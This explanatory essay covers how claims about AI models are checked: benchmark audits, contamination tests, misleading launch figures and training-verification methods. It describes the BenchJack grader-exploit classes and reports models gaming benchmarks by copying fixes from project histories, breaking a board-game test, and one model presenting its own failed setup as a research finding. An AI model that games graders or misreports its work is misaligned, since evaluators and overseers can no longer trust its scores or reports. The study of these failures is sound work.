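Other tests try to identify a model from its replies. LLMmap, a 2025 method, does this with a set of prompts and was over 95% accurate across 42 model versions. It would expose a provider that sold one known model under another's name, but it reveals little about a model it has no data on.

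Li's 2026 work on obscure facts led to a more unusual test, which compares models' mistakes. Two good models will often give the same right answer when asked what year a small college opened, but they are much less likely to independently give the same wrong year. If they keep making identical mistakes, one probably derives from the other or they share a common ancestor. Li used this test to distinguish lightly modified models from completely retrained ones, including closed models.

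For a closed model, though, outsiders have no official weights to compare with. The best they can do is save a large set of replies on release day and repeat the same prompts later. A clear difference would show that something had changed since then, but not whether the model they prompted on release day was the one that earned the scores in the launch post.

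## Why a reproducible score can still mislead

An outsider who matches every setting can reproduce the published score without showing that the model has the ability the test is named after, because memorized answers or a faulty grader can produce the same score on every run. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks, including contaminated data, gaming and commercial pressure to post record scores.

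### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark made from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and writes its own fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests that the model doesn't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard entry in launch announcements.

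OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

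This figure applies only to the 138 tasks in the audit, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to all 500. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Faulty tests are probably much rarer among the 362 unaudited tasks, because OpenAI picked the tasks that a strong model had trouble with. But a test that accepts wrong solutions makes a task look easy, so this audit would have missed most flaws of that kind.

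Most of the flaws the review found made tests reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix that the description didn't specify. For example, the tests for one task import a new function by name, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. One task's description covers a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests cover three.

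If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could earn legitimately would be 83.6%, 2.7 points above the record at the time. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that wasn't in the task description, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, a web framework, had added this option around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the record had risen in six months.

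### Looking for memorized answers

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the answers and had up to 15 turns to draw details out of each model. Other AI judges rated how much each model revealed and checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of the answers itself.

Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix from the task's ID alone. Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the original code. GPT-5.2 wrote the correct fix for another task after a one-line hint, which is weaker evidence because the hint described most of what the fix had to do.

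This is convincing evidence that all three models were trained on some of the material. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so readers can't use the result to correct any model's score. The result also doesn't show that any developer trained on the benchmark deliberately. The projects are popular and public, and Django's code and release notes contain some of the answers, so a developer could have trained on those answers unintentionally.

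*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Oren and colleagues, describes a statistical test for contamination that uses the order of a benchmark's questions. The tester compares the probability the model gives to the published order with the probabilities it gives to 99 random orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file has only a 1% chance of ranking it first. However, the test requires the model's probabilities for text the tester supplies, which most providers of closed models don't offer. It also can't detect answers the model learned from somewhere else, such as release notes.

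OpenAI had a conflict of interest in this audit. It helped build SWE-bench Verified, its models compete on it, and a company can benefit from retiring a test its rivals do well on. But OpenAI was also criticizing its own work and reporting contamination in its own model. Anyone can check its examples of faulty tests, because the tasks are public. The contamination results are harder to check, because OpenAI published only a few of the transcripts.

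### SWE-bench Pro and MMLU

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation within months, after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. Those counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the whole public set, so they aren't comparable with the 59.4%.

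Models can pass many of the broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, about 30 by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered them, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

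An outsider audited the whole set and found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable (*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, LessWrong). This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass. The outsider reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

Multiple-choice tests contain errors too. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions, examined 69 disputed ones, and found that the official answer was wrong in 63, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). A model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on at least 63 of the 5,406, or about 1.2 points. A perfect score would be suspicious, because the model would have to give all 63 wrong answers to get it.

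### Near-perfect scores without doing the tasks

Many newer benchmarks test models as agents. The model does a task on a computer, and the benchmark's software checks the result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a program could get a high score on these benchmarks without doing the tasks. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, began with known cases of cheating and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

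| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The model and the grader share an environment, so the model can alter the grading |
| Answers within reach | The model can find the reference solution while it works |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs code or data that the model supplied |
| Manipulable AI judge | Text in a reply can influence the AI that marks it |
| Weak matching | The grader gives credit for expected words instead of a correct answer |
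| Gaps in the scoring logic | The model can get full credit for something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted results | The grader relies on output that the model could have changed |
| Excessive permissions | The model has more access to the machine or the internet than it needs |

They then built BenchJack, an automated auditor that runs on a coding agent. It works out how a benchmark grades its tasks, searches the code for these flaws, and writes a program to score as high as possible without solving any tasks. The program must run the benchmark the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

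BenchJack audited ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. It scored below 90% on the other, AgentBench, which mixes different kinds of tasks. It reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or an entire benchmark. How much of a benchmark a flaw affects matters more than the number of flaws, because one flaw that affects the entire benchmark can be enough for a near-perfect score.

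Fixing the flaws was often difficult. One round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them. Three rounds brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits in those two, but another attacker might. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first round because the weakness was in their basic design.

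### Have real models done this?

BenchJack shows that a program designed to cheat can succeed, but this isn't evidence that any published score came from cheating. The scores suggest that models weren't cheating routinely, because a model that regularly exploited the worst flaw in SWE-bench Verified would score close to 100%, and the record in February 2026 was 80.9%.

Some models have cheated on benchmarks. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break its board-game benchmark. METR's two very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol also came from attempts in which the model exploited the test.

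Wang and colleagues give another example, IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers came from looking up the fix in the project's history. It might have solved some of those tasks anyway, so its score without the lookups wouldn't necessarily be a quarter lower. The paper's second-hand examples also need checking, because it describes the flaws OpenAI found in its February audit as tests that accept wrong solutions, when most of the flawed tests rejected correct ones.

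These cases show that cheating can affect published scores, but not how common it is. Readers can often detect cheating from the transcripts, which record what the model did on each task, but not from a total score alone.

### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Even a clean test with a secure grader may be a poor guide to how useful a model is. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, the Epoch Capabilities Index. But on the work tasks that Hong gave them in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

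*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of this test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. The score is the share of the requirements for a human employee's work that the model met, so 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task to the model. The top two models that October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

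The models tended to do better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those requiring judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An ordinary benchmark question wouldn't reveal this mistake, because someone else has already designed the experiment.

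The 17-point gap may be partly due to the index averaging over different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores for the earlier pair of models of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Small differences on the index don't mean much either, since Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October put Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164.

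The work test has weaknesses of its own. With so few tasks, one or two unusual results can shift an average noticeably. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin on the average gap would be

$$2.23 \times \frac{20}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 13 \text{ points.}$$

A 17-point gap would then be larger than chance would usually produce, but not if the standard deviation were 30 points. Hong and colleagues also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. This keeps the test difficult, but the average therefore underestimates how much of Epoch AI's work a model can do.

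Testing models on different tasks can also put a different model first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, although they consider it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. So although the Epoch AI result is good evidence that an index can miss a large difference, it is only weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better model for most work.

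How testers count partial success also matters. On the Remote Labor Index, a project counts only if human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid freelancer's. By this standard, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These scores are compatible with the much higher ones at Epoch AI, which gives a model credit for the parts it does well. If Epoch AI had graded October's work only as acceptable or not, the leaders' 65% would have been zero.

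### Private questions and other remedies

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against contamination, but it prevents other outsiders from checking them. OpenAI and the LessWrong auditor could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because 731 of its tasks are public. If all the tasks had been private, readers would have had to take the benchmark makers' word that the tests were sound.

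Private tests are also not fully secret, because anyone who runs one on a closed model through an API has to send the questions to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but outsiders will find it hard to check compliance.

A tester can publish some questions, keep the rest private and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A model that does much better on the public questions may have memorized them. But with 100 questions in each set and scores around 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the comparison would detect only severe contamination. The two sets also have to be equally difficult.

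For public questions, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find the benchmark and remove it from their training data. Both are easy to add, but canary strings work only if everyone who copies the questions keeps the string and developers filter for it.

Writing new questions after a model's training has ended gives better protection, since the model can't have memorized them. This is expensive to repeat for every model generation. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts privately write work tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach OpenAI describes as resource-intensive. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, in which case a change in scores no longer shows how much models have improved.

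Isolated grading means running the grader where the model can't reach it and removing the answers from the model's environment. It is worth doing for any agent benchmark. The main drawbacks are that it takes engineering time and makes new scores hard to compare with older ones. It can also make the test less realistic if it removes tools, such as internet access, that a person doing the job would have. It doesn't address contamination or badly written tests.

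Publishing transcripts would let outsiders see whether a model solved a task or copied the answer. Reading the failures also helps find bad questions, and Bean and colleagues include this kind of error analysis among their eight recommendations. But transcripts usually contain the questions and often the answers, so publishing them from a private test makes the test public. They may also reveal reasoning that the developer wants to keep confidential. The tester could show them to a few independent reviewers instead, but everyone else would have to trust those reviewers.

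Independent reviews of benchmarks are still at an early stage. Epoch AI began publishing them in October 2026, and in a batch later that month it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. It couldn't reach a verdict on four others for lack of information. A tester who needs to keep a test secret now could still publish its questions and transcripts after replacing it. Outsiders could then check the old scores, though probably too late to help most customers who had chosen a model because of them.

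## Launch claims that proved misleading

Launch claims have misled readers in four main ways: the figure was false, it described a different system from the one on sale, it appeared beside a rival's figure that was measured differently, or it was the best of several results and the others were left out. Few of the well-documented cases since 2021 involve a plainly false figure.

### Wu Dao 2.0's 1.75 trillion parameters

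On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a largely state-funded institute, launched Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and called it "the world's largest ever". Du (2021) observed in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* that such numbers attract attention, which helps a lab with hiring and business.

Wu Dao probably did have 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but the comparison was poor because the two models used their parameters differently. According to *GLM-130B*, a 2022 post by Tsinghua KEG, a university group that helped build Wu Dao, the model started as a 4.8-billion-parameter dense model, which the builders extended with 480 experts. If the shared parts hold *s* billion parameters and each expert holds *e* billion, then *s* + *e* = 4.8 and *s* + 480*e* = 1,750, so *e* is about 3.6 and *s* about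 1.2. Each token would use 4.8 billion parameters if it passed through one expert, or 8.4 billion if it passed through two. GPT-3 used all 175 billion, so it would have done roughly 21 to 36 times as much work per token as Wu Dao.

Du's launch-day article mentioned the mixture-of-experts design, and the builders themselves gave the 4.8 billion figure over a year later. They added that mixture-of-experts models perform worse than dense models of the same size. Their next model was dense and had 130 billion parameters.

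### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote that its 90.0% on MMLU made it the first model to outperform human experts on that test. Their chart compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4, using OpenAI's reported scores where these existed, including 86.4% on MMLU.

The two scores came from different methods. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 five worked examples before each question. Google had Ultra write out its reasoning up to 32 times and took the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. If they didn't, it used the model's direct answer. The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, has the scores for both models under both methods:

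| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32 attempts with reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 on MMLU by 2.8 points when both models were allowed repeated attempts and trailed by 2.7 when neither was, but Google's chart implied a lead of 3.6. The claim that Ultra beat human experts also depended on the method. Google put the experts' score at 89.8%, which Ultra exceeded by 0.2 points with repeated attempts and fell short of by 6 without them. A 0.2-point lead also means little because MMLU's answer key has known errors.

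Journalists found the mismatch by reading the report, and The Decoder pointed it out in its coverage of the launch. A week later, Microsoft used a more elaborate prompting method to get 90.10% out of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks*. Google had justified its new approach in the launch post by saying that it let Gemini think more carefully about hard questions. That may well be true, but it doesn't justify comparing the result with a GPT-4 score obtained without that approach.

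### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup OthersideAI, released Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the best open-source model in the world and published scores including 99.2% on GSM8K.

Reflection 70B's weights were public, so others could test them. Within days Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than the Llama model it came from, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave a few testers access to a private version. Artificial Analysis got better results from that version but couldn't confirm which model it was. A second set of public weights again did worse than the private version, and users found signs that Reflection's API sometimes passed requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. VentureBeat's *Reflection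 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024) reported that Shumer apologized within a week for getting ahead of himself.

Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, gave a fuller reply about a month later. He published the weights, the data, the evaluation code and new scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) compares the new scores with the old ones.

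| Benchmark | Claimed in September | Rerun in October |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary blamed the inflated MATH and GSM8K scores on a bug in how the evaluation code handled replies from an outside API. The model made six times as many errors on GSM8K as claimed, though the drop in its score looks small. Chaudhary denied that the API had ever relayed Claude's answers, and said some of the odd replies that mentioned Claude came from the model itself.

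Some critics weren't convinced, and one pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model whose behavior matched the explanation. Outsiders can't settle this by testing the published files, because the results wouldn't show which model produced the scores in September. At least two of the original scores were wrong, but it is still unclear whether anyone intended to deceive.

### o3 on FrontierMath

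OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch AI's own test of the released model, published on 18 April 2025, found a score of about 10%.

The December score was probably genuine, but for a different system from the one OpenAI released. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, described the public version as a different model, tuned for chat and products. The foundation added that every version on sale used less computation than the one it had tested. According to the same article, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimized the released version for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark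 results might differ.

Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch's test had 290. This difference can't fully explain the gap in scores. The released model solved 10% of the 290 problems, or 29, and even if all 29 were among the original 180, it would have scored only 16% on that set.

The four-month delay came mostly from the release schedule, since outsiders couldn't test o3 until OpenAI put it on sale. Until then, they had only OpenAI's figure for how good the model was at mathematics.

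OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public the day the company announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI can still test any model and publish the results. It conceded that it should have been more open about its relationship with OpenAI.

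OpenAI's access to the solutions gave readers a good reason to want an independent score, but none was available for four months. That access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the solutions. The released model's poor score is mild evidence that it didn't, because a model that had memorized the answers would probably have done better.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, gets replies from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. The site then calculates each model's strength *π* from the votes, on the assumption that

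$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The published score is a logarithm of this strength. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 400 points should win ten times for every loss.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Meta had customized the ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to please voters, and the version people could download was different. Within days, after users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and promised to rank the downloadable version. Its statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), said Meta should have made the customization clearer. LMArena attributed the problem to Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy and began rewriting that policy.

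### Two million votes and 27 private variants

Three weeks later, researchers led by Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, published a study of it, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The study combined records of about two million votes and examined 243 models from 42 providers.

The researchers' best-known finding is that providers could test unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and withdraw the models without making the scores public. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 privately tested models from Meta and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate image leaderboard. They saw none from academic labs.

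The researchers asked each model which company made it, and assigned it to a company if the answers were consistent. Those answers can be wrong, so the exact count of 27 is uncertain. The researchers published the models' code names and invited corrections.

They also found some companies received far more data than others. OpenAI's models took part in 20.4% of the comparisons and Google's in 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7%. On its busiest day, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of votes, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the startup Reka.

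This matters because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt that voters send it, and some prompts repeat. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test the effect of such data, the researchers fine-tuned one small model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, these models won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against a Llama model. Their MMLU scores barely changed and, if anything, fell slightly. So the model seems to have learned what Arena's users ask for and like, rather than gaining general knowledge. But an AI judge picked the winners, so the gain with human voters could be quite different.

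Singh and colleagues' last complaint was about retired models. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the prompts of its time, which can distort the ranking as users' questions change. They argue that this mostly hurts open models, but the difference is modest, with about 88% of open-weight models affected, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

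### The best of 27 equally good models

Private testing can raise a score even if every variant is equally good. Each variant's measured score is its true score plus a random error, and a company that picks the highest score tends to pick a lucky error. For any one variant, the chance that the error is below 1.95 standard errors is about 97.5%. The chance that this holds for all 27 is

$$0.975^{27} \approx 0.50.$$

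Half the time, the best of the 27 is at least 1.95 standard errors too high, and on average it is 2.0 standard errors too high.

The size of that excess in points depends on the number of votes. Between two evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate after *n* votes is 0.5/√*n*, and each percentage point is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale. With 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, or 11 points on the scale, so the winner's score is about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes per variant, it is about 13 points too high.

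Singh and colleagues entered the same model on the leaderboard twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. The leaderboard's operators replied that the margins of error, roughly 21 points each way, overlap, and they're right that the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that could publish only the higher score would have gained four places from that noise.

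The researchers' simulation gives much larger effects, but its reported results are inconsistent. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from testing only 10. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. In the operators' simulation of identical models, based on real votes, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each added only about 11 points. The calculation above gives about 14 points for the same case, so the operators' figure is plausible.

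But the 27 variants presumably weren't identical, and picking the best of several different models can raise the score more than picking the luckiest of several identical ones. The note treats this as harmless, since a benchmark should help a company find its best model. That's reasonable if voters prefer the variant because it is more useful, but less reasonable if they prefer its style. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well. More votes would remove the luck but not the advantage of an appealing style. If a company then releases a different variant, as Meta did, customers don't get the model that won.

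### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the study. The company, which runs the leaderboard and now calls itself Arena, said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. It also said that open models had 40.9% of the votes, whereas it read the study as claiming 8.8%. The difference is mostly in labels, because Singh and colleagues counted open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones. Their two shares add up to 38.6%.

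LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed with this answer, because a company could still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and keep the rest secret. He wanted each top score to list how many variants the company had tried and how each one scored.

The rules have become stricter since then. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* classed the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people had voted on it after its release. A company that previewed a model publicly on the site had to confirm in writing that it would release the same one, and Arena would remove the model if it differed. Retired models now appear on a public list. The April rules also let a provider choose the standing instructions for its public model, which could again have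 made the ranked version behave differently from the one customers get. That provision is missing from the October version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

These changes deal fairly well with the Llama 4 problem, and the fresh votes reduce the effect of luck. But Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' two most important recommendations, which were to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants tested at once, perhaps at three. Companies can still test several variants and see the results privately, so a reader who sees a top score doesn't know how many other variants from the same company it beat.

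### GPT-6 Astra's changing launch figures

OpenAI published the launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had changed several of the benchmark figures by the next evening. OpenAI raised some of Astra's scores and lowered some of those for Anthropic's models.

The changes Forlini describes favored OpenAI, but that doesn't prove a claim was misleading. The first version may have contained mistakes, and correcting them within a day is better than leaving them. Outsiders can't tell which version is more accurate without the settings behind both.

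A clearer case from 2026 is Elon Musk's claim of one gigawatt at Colossus 2, which satellite images contradicted.

### How outsiders found out

| Claim | What was wrong | What revealed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0's size | Unlike comparison | The builders' own account | Over a year |
| Gemini Ultra's lead on MMLU | Unlike comparison | Google's technical report | About a week at most |
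| Reflection 70B's scores | False figures | Public weights and independent testers | Days |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Different system | Release of the model and an independent tester | Four months |
| Llama 4's Arena rank | Different system | Public weights and users' questions | Days |
| Llama 4's private variants | Selected result | Researchers' queries to anonymous models | About three weeks |
| Colossus 2's power | False figure | Satellite images | Not clear |

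DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure would fit in the table as an unlike comparison, though mostly people outside DeepSeek made that comparison. Some cases, such as IQuest-Coder-V1's SWE-bench score, fit none of the four types. The model got part of that score by looking up the fixes.

Outsiders corrected claims fastest when the weights were public. They challenged the claims about Reflection 70B and Llama 4 within days, because anyone could download the model and see that it didn't match the claim. With o3, they had to wait until they could buy access, but Epoch AI then found the discrepancy almost at once because it had the benchmark questions and was willing to test the model on them. If OpenAI had never released o3, the 25.2% score would probably still be unchallenged.

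Outsiders relied on Google's own disclosure to check the Gemini Ultra comparison. Ultra wasn't on sale in December 2023, so they couldn't rerun its scores. Microsoft could use GPT-4's API to test how a different prompt affected GPT-4's score, but only Google could supply Ultra's 83.7%. If Google had published the chart without the full table, readers might have suspected an unfair comparison but couldn't have shown that it changed the winner.

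The table can include only misleading claims that someone caught. All but two are benchmark results, and none is a false count of training tokens or a false figure for a closed model's training compute. This doesn't show that developers report those figures more honestly, because false ones may be harder to catch. Suppose developers published ten false benchmark scores and ten false token counts, and outsiders had an 80% chance of catching each false score but a 5% chance of catching each false count. The table would then include about eight scores and, more often than not, no token counts.

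## Cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and repeated computation

Researchers have designed ways for a developer to prove figures such as its token count or compute while showing the model to nobody, or only to one trusted auditor. These methods repeat some of the computation, prove it mathematically, or have the hardware record it. All of them take preparation, and most published tests use models far smaller than frontier models.

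### Commitments

Most of these methods start with a commitment, in which the developer publishes a short fingerprint of a file but keeps the file secret. The fingerprint usually comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of perhaps 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the developer publishes a hash of its model's weights at launch and later shows the weights to an auditor, the auditor can hash them and check whether the two strings match.

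For a large collection of files, the developer can hash each file, then hash the results in pairs until one hash is left, and publish that hash. It can later reveal one file out of a million, along with about 20 other hashes, and anyone can confirm that the file was in the collection when the hash was published.

If Meta had published the hash of the Llama 4 Maverick variant it entered on the leaderboard, anyone who downloaded the public weights could have seen that they were a different file. But such a commitment doesn't prove that a figure is true, because a developer can hash an invented training log as easily as a real one. It only forces the developer to decide what to claim before it knows which parts an auditor will check.

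### Re-running parts of the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that developers keep a transcript of each large training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints. An auditor could then repeat parts of the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) developed this into a set of tests.

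Before training, the developer hashes every piece of data and uses the result to generate the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one document would change the whole order, so the developer can't easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. Afterwards the auditor picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the second. If *W*₀ and *W*₁ are the two checkpoints and *W*′ is the auditor's result, the error is

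$$\frac{\lVert W' - W_1 \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert W' - W_0 \rVert + \lVert W_1 - W_0 \rVert\right)},$$

which is the gap between the two results divided by the average distance the parameters moved. A genuine segment gives a small error.

This method could establish the number of training tokens, and from that the training compute. The auditor doesn't need to repeat much of the run. Suppose 1% of the segments are false, the auditor checks 300 at random, and a check always exposes a false segment. The chance of catching at least one is

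$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

Someone who exaggerates a headline figure would have to fake much more than 1%. If a tenth of the claimed tokens were invented, 29 checks would give the same 95% chance, and if half were invented, five would be enough.

Even so, checking a frontier model takes a lot of computation and storage. Checking 300 segments out of 10,000 means repeating 3% of the training. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro that is about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Storing 10,000 checkpoints of 1.6 trillion parameters at two bytes each would take 32 petabytes. Saving fewer checkpoints would make each segment longer, so repeating one would take more computation.

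Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs less compute. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so an auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer says it had just used. This test could reveal that a developer had overstated its token count by skipping some of the claimed data. With 1% of the data, their new tests used 1.3% of the original training compute. The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and the largest model tested was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

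A developer can also lie by leaving data out of its transcript, which is harder to catch. The memory test can't detect the omitted data, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Re-running the right segment would reveal it, but the auditor would probably miss a modest amount added to a few segments. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance, and developers of frontier models now use a lot of it. The auditor has to see the data, weights and code, so everyone else has to trust the auditor.

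### When honest chips disagree

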